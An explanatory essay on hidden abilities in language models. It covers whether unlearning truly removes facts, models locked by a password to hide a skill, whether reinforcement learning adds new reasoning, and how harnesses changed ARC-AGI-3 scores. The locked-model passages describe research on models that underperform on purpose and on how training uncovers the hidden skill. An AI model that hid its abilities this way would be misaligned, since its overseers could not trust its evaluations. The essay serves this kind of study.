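Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They take a set of facts that are independent of each other, apply an unlearning method to all of them, retrain the model on some, and test it on the rest.

Suppose a model knows the years of 100 events. After unlearning, it scores 25 per cent on four-option questions about them, the same as guessing. Researchers then retrain it on 80 of the events and test it on the other 20. The 80 dates don't reveal the other 20, so a model that had lost those 20 would get about five right. If this model gets 17 right, the retraining must have undone whatever was hiding those dates, because it can't have taught them.

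Deeb and Roger compare the result with the original model, which never went through unlearning but gets the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts / accuracy of the original model on them

If the original model gets 18 right, the recovery rate in the example is 17/18, or 94 per cent. A model without the ability could still score 28 per cent by guessing five answers correctly.

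The researchers ran the experiment mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using three unlearning methods. One method trains the model to predict the unwanted facts badly, another disturbs its internal state when the unwanted subject comes up, and the third trains it on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. For each set, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. When unlearning did little harm to the model's other knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method. Strengthening one method until accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25 per cent brought it no closer to removing the dates, and the model still knew most of them after retraining.

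This design answers the objection that fine-tuning may create the ability it seems to reveal. Retraining changes the weights, but the retraining data contains none of the information the test requires.

One limit of this test is that failing to recover the facts wouldn't prove they were gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover others. Deeb and Roger tested a mild version of this problem. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them. The hidden birthdays were therefore still in the first half. The model's accuracy on them had dropped from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent.

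The other limit matters more for abilities. Deeb and Roger say that the method does not work for skills such as programming, because examples of a skill are not independent. The small network that learned to add on a clock was trained on 30 per cent of the sums and learned a method that solved the rest. If a model is retrained on half of all sums and gets the other half right, it may have recovered an ability to add that it already had, or it may have learned to add from the retraining. The transfer from mathematics to programming in the locked models comes closest to such a test for skills.

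### Is a locked ability like one nobody locked?

The main objection to all the work on locked models is that the lock is artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give reasons why a natural hidden ability might be harder to recover. The password may work as one simple switch, whereas a natural failure may depend on the prompt in more complicated ways. A locked model was also trained directly to give strong answers when the password is present, which may keep those answers easy to recover. And it learned its weak answers from a model that imitated the strong one, so some of them are correct by design. A model that has never connected an ability to ordinary prompts may produce no good answers for training to reward.

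They tested part of this. Fine-tuning often changes a network only superficially, so a lock added at the end of training might be easier to remove than one present from the start. They trained small transformers, with 18 million weights, to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. When the password was missing, the networks were trained to leave the digits unchanged for half of the 32 functions. Some networks learned the full task first and acquired the lock through fine-tuning, while others trained with the lock from the beginning. Those locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small.

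The birthday results suggest instead that an artificial ability can be more fragile than a natural one. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birth years and then applied unlearning. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate after retraining was below 35 per cent, compared with at least 88 per cent for facts the models had learned in their original training. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 per cent at best after the same retraining, so the two methods may really have erased them. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge acquired by fine-tuning is shallow and easy to remove. However, Greenblatt and colleagues used fine-tuning mostly to add the lock, and the programming ability behind it came largely from ordinary training.

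Some abilities that nobody hid on purpose were also easy to recover. The word "Okay" was enough to bring out Olmo's ability to solve word problems, and the models in *Bits That Count* had no passwords either. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the point at which weaker models began to answer exam questions, but this case is less clear because the benefit kept growing with more data.

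These examples are a biased sample, though. Researchers know about a naturally hidden ability only because some prompt or training revealed it, and an ability that no method reveals looks the same as no ability. They can see a method fail to find an ability only when someone has hidden it on purpose, as when reinforcement learning failed on the models locked to produce random tokens.

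## Reasoning after reinforcement learning: old ability or new?

Reinforcement learning failed on the models locked to produce random tokens because it can only reward answers that a model already gives now and then. The same limit is central to a dispute about reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Reinforcement learning made these models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it taught them new ways to reason or only made them do reliably what their base models could do occasionally.

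### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key or by running tests on a piece of code. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
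3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the comparison that GRPO, a widely used algorithm, makes in the third step. Each answer gets an "advantage":

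advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and the advantage is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a correct answer changes the weights more when correct answers are rare. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards from that group have no effect.

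A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will therefore have a correct answer to learn from in about 8 per cent of its groups. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 will contain a correct answer, so training will probably never reward one.

The program usually checks only the final result, so it also rewards correct answers that the model reached badly. In one example from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, a model answered a geometry problem with only the number 40, which happened to be right. The paper also describes training a model on one problem at a time. Problems that the model had rarely solved gave the most erratic results, and some made it worse at mathematics.

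### Many attempts at the same problem

To find out what a base model could already do, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A problem that a model solves in 1 per cent of its samples has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent. If the model solves it in 0.1 per cent of samples, its pass@256 is about 23 per cent. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

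Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and also used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six tests ranged from GSM8K's word problems to the 2024 AIME competition. They put no solved examples in the prompt, so that the base models would get no extra help.

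At k = 1, the trained models were ahead. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every test. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest base model could solve around 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested two trained models known for their AIME scores, and the base models overtook these too, despite trailing by nearly 30 per cent at the start. The pattern was the same for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, although most of the models in those experiments had learned to follow instructions before reinforcement learning.

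It may seem odd that training can improve a model's first attempt and yet leave it worse off over 256 attempts. An invented test with only two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 62% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training has made the model reliable on A but unable to solve B, so the base model is ahead from the ninth attempt onward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give this explanation for the crossing curves in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. It also fits the results of Yue and colleagues, who found that after training more problems had success rates near 100 per cent, but more also had a rate of zero. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

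### Were the solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the reasoning seen in the trained models. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. They also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a low value means that the text is probable under the base model. The trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as those of the base model's own likelier solutions.

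The perplexity result is weaker than it looks. It covers only two problems, and an average over a long solution can hide a few very unlikely tokens. Suppose the base model gives ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a thousand each. The solution's perplexity is then only about 7 per cent higher than if those ten tokens were certain, but the chance of choosing all ten is 1 in 10³⁰. If a solution needs such tokens to work, the base model will almost never find it.

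Training on another model's solutions, known as distillation, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every k they tried. This makes sense because a reward gives at most one bit of information about each answer, while a written solution can include steps the model would never have tried.

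Reinforcement learning also left much of the base models' potential unused. With each of six training algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues leave open whether training on a larger scale would eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

### Lucky guesses

Guessing is more likely to succeed when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance that at least one of 1,024 guesses is right is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64 per cent. Yue and colleagues examined solutions from 2,048 samples for the hardest AIME problems, and that many random guesses would include the right answer about 87 per cent of the time.

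Both models get the same number of attempts, but guessing may still favour the base model, because its answers are more varied and so more likely to include the right one by chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, sampled 16 answers to each of 120 AIME problems. Their base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers per problem, compared with 8.0 for the trained version.

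Yue and colleagues addressed this objection by reading the reasoning. For each problem that a model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts, they looked for at least one correct answer with valid steps. On GSM8K, they found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they found one for five of the base model's six problems, excluding a seventh that was unclear, and four of the trained model's six.

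So the base model did find real solutions to most of these problems. But the AIME numbers are very small, and the published curves still count lucky answers. The programming results are better evidence, because a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a guess, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too.

Too small a k can mislead in the other direction. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion weights kept a clear lead over their untrained versions as k increased, and takes this as a sign that training had improved the larger models' reasoning. But the comparison stopped at k = 16, and the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

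### Layout first, some reasoning later

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that a base model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that the trained version got right. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

However, the base model could already solve many of these problems sometimes. A single sample was right 23.5 per cent of the time on average, and four samples were enough to solve about 60 per cent of the problems. The experiment shows how misleading one deterministic answer can be, but it provides little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

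Du, Tang and colleagues looked for what training had changed inside another model of the same size, which could already follow instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each internal state down into a few "features" from a large set. Researchers can then try to work out what a feature stands for from the text on which it is active. The features that training strengthened most were active on arithmetic signs, line breaks, the beginnings of new steps and the symbols that mark off a formula. Some features for the content of the problem, such as its objects and units, became weaker.

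The training program accepted an answer only between certain markers, so the researchers scored the model with and without that requirement. They also took the untrained model and strengthened the same features while it wrote:

| | Correct and properly marked | Correct in any form | Properly marked, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After 600 training steps | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
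| Untrained, with the features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The model's training score more than tripled, mostly because the model wrote its answers where the scoring program would look for them. The small differences in the middle column are within the margin of error.

Du, Tang and colleagues attributed the plateau at the end of the 600 steps to a training schedule that made each adjustment smaller than the last. They then trained the model for 2,000 more steps with adjustments of constant size. Nearly all the answers were then properly marked, and the share correct in any form reached 40.8 per cent, up from 30.0 per cent before any training. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They also cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and others, as evidence that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

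Their own experiment doesn't show that the range grew. They ran the 64-sample test on a different model, so the untrained model may also have been able to solve the problems behind the rise to 40.8 per cent in a few more attempts.

Some evidence suggests that training added more than a habit of presentation. Du, Tang and colleagues found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing a set of layout features made almost no difference. Yet holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the base model improved its accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answers but faded during the base model's. A single intervention could strengthen the habit of marking answers, but it could not reproduce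 whatever sustained the arithmetic in the trained model.

Adding solved examples to the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, almost the 76.0 per cent that the trained model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised the base model's score from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, while the trained model scored 61.4 per cent. The examples therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement that came from training on the easier test, but only about a third of it on the harder one.

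### A few decisions on hard problems

A fixed two-token opening had been enough for the base model Olmo to match reinforcement learning on MATH-500. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how much an opening would help on harder problems, using the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of their base model, Qwen3-4B, from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The trained version began its answers with "Alright", so the researchers made the base model do the same.

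They also built a hybrid in which both models predict the next token from the text so far. The software samples a token from the base model unless the models' top choices differ, in which case it uses the trained model's choice. The top choices differed on about 4 per cent of tokens, always including the first.

| How the answer was written | Correct | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
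| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The opening word accounts for about a third of the gain, and the later choices add more. Using the base model's own top token at those points helped much less than using the trained model's.

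Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers by the hybrid, all to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the replacements only changed ordinary wording. A few were more suggestive, such as when the trained model put "Wait" after a total and then checked for double counting. The trained model used "Wait" about six times per answer, and the base model hardly ever did. But when the researchers inserted the word by a fixed rule, after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent, so the benefit must depend on stopping to check at the right moment.

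The experiment locates the difference between the two models in a small number of decisions, but making those decisions well may be the hard part of solving the problem. The hybrid's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens. The trained model supplied some 250 of them, and it chose each one after reading the problem and all the work so far. That is far more help than "Alright", which is the same for every problem, so the result does not show that the base model had 90 per cent of the ability and lacked only a few words. Perplexity is averaged over all tokens, so it can be a poor guide to a difference that lies in a few of them.

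With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The hybrid solved 67.5 per cent. Its lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices seem to be more useful than its own pass@256 indicates, since they help most when a more varied model writes the rest. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have written. The hybrid mixes two models, and a limited number of attempts can't show everything a model might write.

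### Five steps in a row

Wang, Li and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning works on skills a model already has, but argue that the result can still be a new ability. They treat the steps of a solution like the digits of a long sum under exact-match scoring, where every one must be right. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct solution is the product of the chances for the separate steps. With five steps and a 30 per cent chance of getting each one right, that chance is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. If training raises the chance for each step to 70 per cent, it becomes 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. Making each step a little more than twice as reliable therefore makes a correct solution about 70 times as likely.

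To test this, the researchers used problems from four invented systems with exact rules, which a model can't have memorised. In one system, a position is three letters, each standing for a number from 0 (A) to 25 (Z). Two positions are combined by adding the numbers in each place, going back to 0 after 25, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Others resemble knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's Cube. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 problems with a single operation each. They then tested the models on 800 problems that needed two to five operations in a row, a kind the models hadn't seen in training.

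They define a problem as out of a model's reach if its success rate is below 2.3 per cent. The figure comes from a statistical rule of thumb that 128 failures in a row give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3/128. A problem is within reach if the rate is at least 12.5 per cent, or one success in eight attempts on average. Training brought within reach 22.6 per cent of the problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts, and the average success rate on these newly reachable problems rose from zero to about 60 per cent. Scores on whole problems also correlated with the product of the scores on their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

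Training had a downside, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary mathematics. The Llama and Gemma models became noticeably worse at some single operations they had mastered, while Qwen lost little.

This is the clearest case here of training turning near-certain failure into frequent success on problems the models had not practised. But 128 failures don't prove that a base model could not solve a problem. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail 128 times in a row about 28 per cent of the time, and would probably solve the problem within a few hundred more attempts.

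The five-step example has the same difficulty. At a success rate of 0.24 per cent, a model has only a 27 per cent chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts, but a 92 per cent chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues treat 1,024 as a realistic number of attempts, so the untrained model could probably already solve the problem by their standard, but not by that of Wang, Li and colleagues. The two groups could therefore agree on every success rate and still disagree about what training had added.

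### One success in a million

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. Harding and Sharadin would not say it can solve the problem, because their definition requires reliable success.

Yet the success rate alone doesn't show how much of the ability is there, because it has to be compared with chance. Succeeding once in a million attempts is far worse than guessing if the answer is a number from 0 to 999, but far better if the answer is a proof of 300 tokens. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a 1 in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ chance of writing any particular proof of that length. Even allowing for the many ways to word a proof, a model that writes a valid one every million attempts must already have most of the ability, since picking one answer out of a million takes only about 20 bits of information.

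Someone still has to supply those 20 bits. A developer with a program that checks proofs can run the model a million times, if the cost is acceptable, and keep the proof that passes. Without such a program, the developer can't tell which of the million candidates is valid. So it is more accurate to credit the ability to the model and the checker together. Yue and colleagues make a related point in saying they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure how useful it is.

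During reinforcement learning, the checker picks out the model's successful answers, and training on them changes the weights so that the model can often succeed without the checker afterwards. But this works directly only on problems that the model solves often enough for a success to turn up during training. If the model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, training has to improve it indirectly, through easier problems that share the same steps. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on single steps raises its success rate on each to 97 per cent, it solves the whole problem 54 per cent of the time.

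### When a combination is a new ability

In that example, the model became much more reliable without needing to be taught how to put the steps together. The same seems true of the experiment with the invented systems. The training problems had only one operation each, so the models' ability to carry a result from one operation to the next must have come from earlier training. Wang, Li and colleagues say that the complex abilities are "reducible to the mastery of constituent atomic tasks". Someone who knew how reliable each step was could have predicted roughly how well the models would do on the whole problem, so by Broad's criterion the ability is not emergent. It may still be new in the practical sense that the model used to fail and now succeeds.

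A stronger claim is that reinforcement learning can teach models how to combine abilities. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Yuan and others argue that models learned to compute f(g(x)) by composing functions they already knew separately, and that the base model lacked this skill.

The product rule suggests a way to tell an old ability from a new one. Suppose a model computes f correctly 95 per cent of the time and g just as often. If computing f(g(x)) only requires doing one after the other, the model should get it right about 90 per cent of the time. If it almost never does, even in thousands of attempts, it lacks a way of combining f and g. Training that raised its score on f(g(x)) to 90 per cent without improving f or g would have added that missing part. Saying that the model's knowledge of f and g had always included the power to combine them would explain its success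 no better than sodium's power to form a soluble compound explains why salt dissolves.

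## One model under two test set-ups: ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the same set of puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and turns during a task. Changing the harness leaves the model's weights alone, so both scores belong to the same model, whereas after reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, one can always ask whether the trained model is still the old one.

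### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell, but has to work out by trial and error what these do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. It published 25 games and held back 110 harder ones. Half of those, the "semi-private" set, are for testing commercial models.

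The score depends on how few actions a model needs. For one level it is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time without penalty. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight. Suppose a model completes only the first three levels of a five-level game, matching the baseline on the first and taking twice the baseline number of actions on the other two. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15 per cent.

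This penalises forgetting, because a model that forgets what a key does must use more moves to find out again. When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5 per cent.

### What each harness keeps

OpenAI learned how much memory mattered when it investigated the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two features of the official harness that lowered Sol's scores. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

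OpenAI changed both. It used "retained reasoning", which keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and "compaction", which replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. With these settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first.

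ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation itself tested Astra under both kinds of set-up. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward but has to decide what to write down. Astra invented a shorthand for this, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve its reasoning, which the testers cannot read, and compact long conversations.

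ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much private reasoning it does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, but the gap is almost as large within the top row. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no private reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

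Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the left-hand column with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately thinks in its visible reply instead, and the Standard harness lets it keep that reply. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, and the scores alone can't confirm it.

Because of the squared term, a model that completed every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline would score about 62.7 per cent, so Astra's score of 62.7 per cent is not the share of levels it solved. Even so, unfinished games probably lowered Astra's score more than wasted moves did. ARC Prize counts 167 cases in which Astra solved the same game at the same setting with both harnesses. With 80 public and semi-private games and six settings, there should be 480 cases in total. The Provider Adapter scores are close to perfect, so Astra must have left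 a great many games unfinished with the Standard harness.

### Which comparison is fair?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its results table compares Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the official harness. A footnote says that Astra ran with two changed settings that match real use better and do not specifically target the test. The technology news site TNW had earlier repeated this mismatched comparison, but its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. That is still a very large improvement in a single model generation.

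ARC Prize likewise argues that Standard scores are comparable because every model gets the same interface, so a difference in score reflects a difference between models. Its caution about harnesses comes from an experiment before the test came out. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one. On another game, it scored 0 per cent with and without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that a score achieved with a specially built harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

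Retained reasoning and compaction are different because nobody designed them for these games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted this distinction after OpenAI published its results for Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that all of a company's customers can use, if testers report them and the cost. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies.

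A shared interface can also be unfair, because it may suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder mentions a dispute over whether the official tests had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. ARC Prize now reports both scores, one for comparing models under identical minimal conditions and one for measuring how well each does with its developer's own memory features. It does not claim that either score shows Astra has human-level general intelligence.

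Some published comparisons also use scores from different sets of games. The Decoder's article puts Sol's 38.3 per cent above Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but Sol earned its score on the public games, while official scores come from the harder semi-private ones. TNW writes that a harness from the chip company Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, lists Nvidia's result as self-reported and on public games, so part of that gain may come from easier games.

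### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model, so they would treat a harness as a background condition and the two results as performances by the same model. On this view, Astra can play these games because under some conditions it reliably succeeds when it "tries", and the Standard harness partly masks that ability.

They would also deny that a fair comparison needs identical conditions. Suppose two experts can both spot a forged vase, but one can do it only while humming show tunes. If the examiner demands silence from both, the test measures how well each copes with silence. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend testing each model under the conditions that suit it best, as long as it is still attempting the task and not, for instance, repeating an answer from its prompt. By this standard, Astra's score is 99.9 per cent, and Sol should get its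 best conditions too. The table in OpenAI's announcement is unfair whether fairness requires identical conditions or the best conditions for each model, because it gives one model its best conditions and the other a harness that hampered it.

The alternative is to attribute the ability to the assembled system. Astra with the Standard harness and Astra with the Provider Adapter are then two systems with different abilities, and neither score is a distorted measurement of the other system's ability. This fits what customers get, since those who leave the two settings off have a system that plays the games worse. TNW makes this distinction when it says that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while OpenAI is selling a model. However, the same article notes that any developer can switch these features on, so OpenAI is also selling most of the system.

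Ascribing the ability to the whole system also doesn't justify ascribing it to the harness, as TNW's headline does. The 62.7 per cent also came from an assembled system, because without software to pass on the moves and notes, Astra would produce a score for the next token and never play a game. With the same two settings, Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on easier games, so the harness can't be what makes Astra nearly perfect.

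The contrast is more extreme with another harness, Prime Agent. Banwait reports that this openly available harness scored 95.5 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 5, according to its developers. Banwait adapted it for an open model in ARC Prize's competition, where everything has to run on one graphics processor within nine hours. The adapted version scored between 0 and 0.27 out of 100 on the hidden games, and the model restarted levels more than 350 times without completing any. The games were harder and the computing budget much smaller, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the harness clearly isn't enough to win by itself.

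Harding and Sharadin's rule for drawing the boundary is that whatever evaluators keep the same in every test of a model can count as part of the model. While ARC Prize used a single official harness, one could have counted that harness as part of every model it tested. Now that ARC Prize uses two, the rule awkwardly makes the harness a background condition again, although the models haven't changed.

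A third set-up is closer to the elaborate software that Harding and Sharadin would say makes a new model. A harness called PRO-LONG let Astra run code, and Astra wrote a set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat, predicting the patrols and checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize says these results describe the model and its tools together and should not be compared with human scores, because the people it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

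That reasoning bears on the main pair of scores, though ARC Prize doesn't make the connection. The human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next and didn't have to rely on notes alone. The Provider Adapter may therefore be the fairer set-up for comparing the model with people, though a preserved record of reasoning is probably more exact than human memory.

The boundary between a model and its set-up also moves over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper points out that chain-of-thought prompting began with outside researchers, as a technique applied to an existing model. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and sold the result as a model, o1. Retained reasoning could also become part of a model, and people would then say that the model remembers what it was thinking.

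### Separate parts, but not strangers

Astra's weights, a store for past reasoning and a code interpreter all exist before anyone combines them, and engineers can examine each alone or in other combinations. In this respect, they are more like sodium and chlorine than the two attention heads of an induction circuit are. The same memory features also worked with Sol. The system therefore meets Broad's requirement that the parts of a whole also occur in other kinds of wholes.

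Yet one of the parts, the model, has been trained to work with another. OpenAI says it trains its models the way it deploys them, with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. No comparable process fits sodium to chlorine. In this respect Astra is like an attention head that formed in the same training as its partner, and the Standard harness runs it without the features it learned to work with. Only the model has adapted, however, because a store of text works the same way whichever model reads it.

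OpenAI's researchers predicted the improvement from the parts, though only in outline. They read Sol's attempts, saw that the harness was discarding the model's plans and older moves, and inferred that keeping them would help. They could not have worked out the exact score of 38.3 per cent by reasoning alone. But anyone with the weights, the harness and the code of the games could compute it move by move, as with the five-cell pattern in the Game of Life. So the system's success isn't emergent by Broad's criterion.

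### The power to succeed when so equipped

A defender of the collapse argument can answer that, even inside the Standard harness, Astra had the power to score 99.9 per cent if it was given retained reasoning and compaction. On this view, the assembled system's ability was in the model all along, just as the power to form a soluble compound was in the sodium.

This is true, but it is also true of models that can't play at all. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human players' moves, to show that public scores are easy to inflate. Any model has the power to "succeed" when given this harness, even one that picks its tokens at random. If such a power were enough for having an ability, every model would be able to do any task for which someone has written down the answers.

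The cases differ in the information the harness supplies. The replay harness contains complete solutions. Banwait's own software for the competition is somewhere in the middle. It turns the grid into a list of objects, computes facts such as which areas are connected, and guesses which of eight roles each object plays in the game. On 23 games that Banwait hadn't used to design it, the geometric facts remained accurate, but the guesses about roles were right only 6 to 50 per cent of the time. Those guesses depend on knowledge about particular games, much of which didn't carry over.

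The Provider Adapter brings no knowledge of any game. It switches on two general settings, which takes two bits of information, and what the memory then holds comes from the game and from Astra's own reasoning about it. This is a strong reason to think that Astra's weights already contained most of what it needed to play well. The memory also helps, because it keeps the conclusions Astra reaches on one move available for the next, much as blank paper helps someone multiplying large numbers by holding their intermediate results.

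Harding and Sharadin's test for an attempt leads to the same conclusion without counting bits. If someone altered a level so that the old route no longer worked, a system that was playing would change its moves. The replay harness would make the same moves as before, so its output isn't directed at winning.

### What a low score can show

GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, scored 0.4 per cent on the official leaderboard, which puzzled OpenAI's own researchers. The two settings nearly tripled Sol's public score, so GPT-5.5's low score didn't establish that OpenAI's models couldn't learn unfamiliar games. A poor result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the model might do better in other conditions.

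A high score is a lower bound on a model's ability only when the success is the model's own, as the replay harness shows. Testers can also inflate a result by running many versions and publishing the best, a practice that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call "benchmaxxing", according to TNW. This can't explain the gap between Astra's two scores, because the Provider Adapter was far ahead at all six settings.

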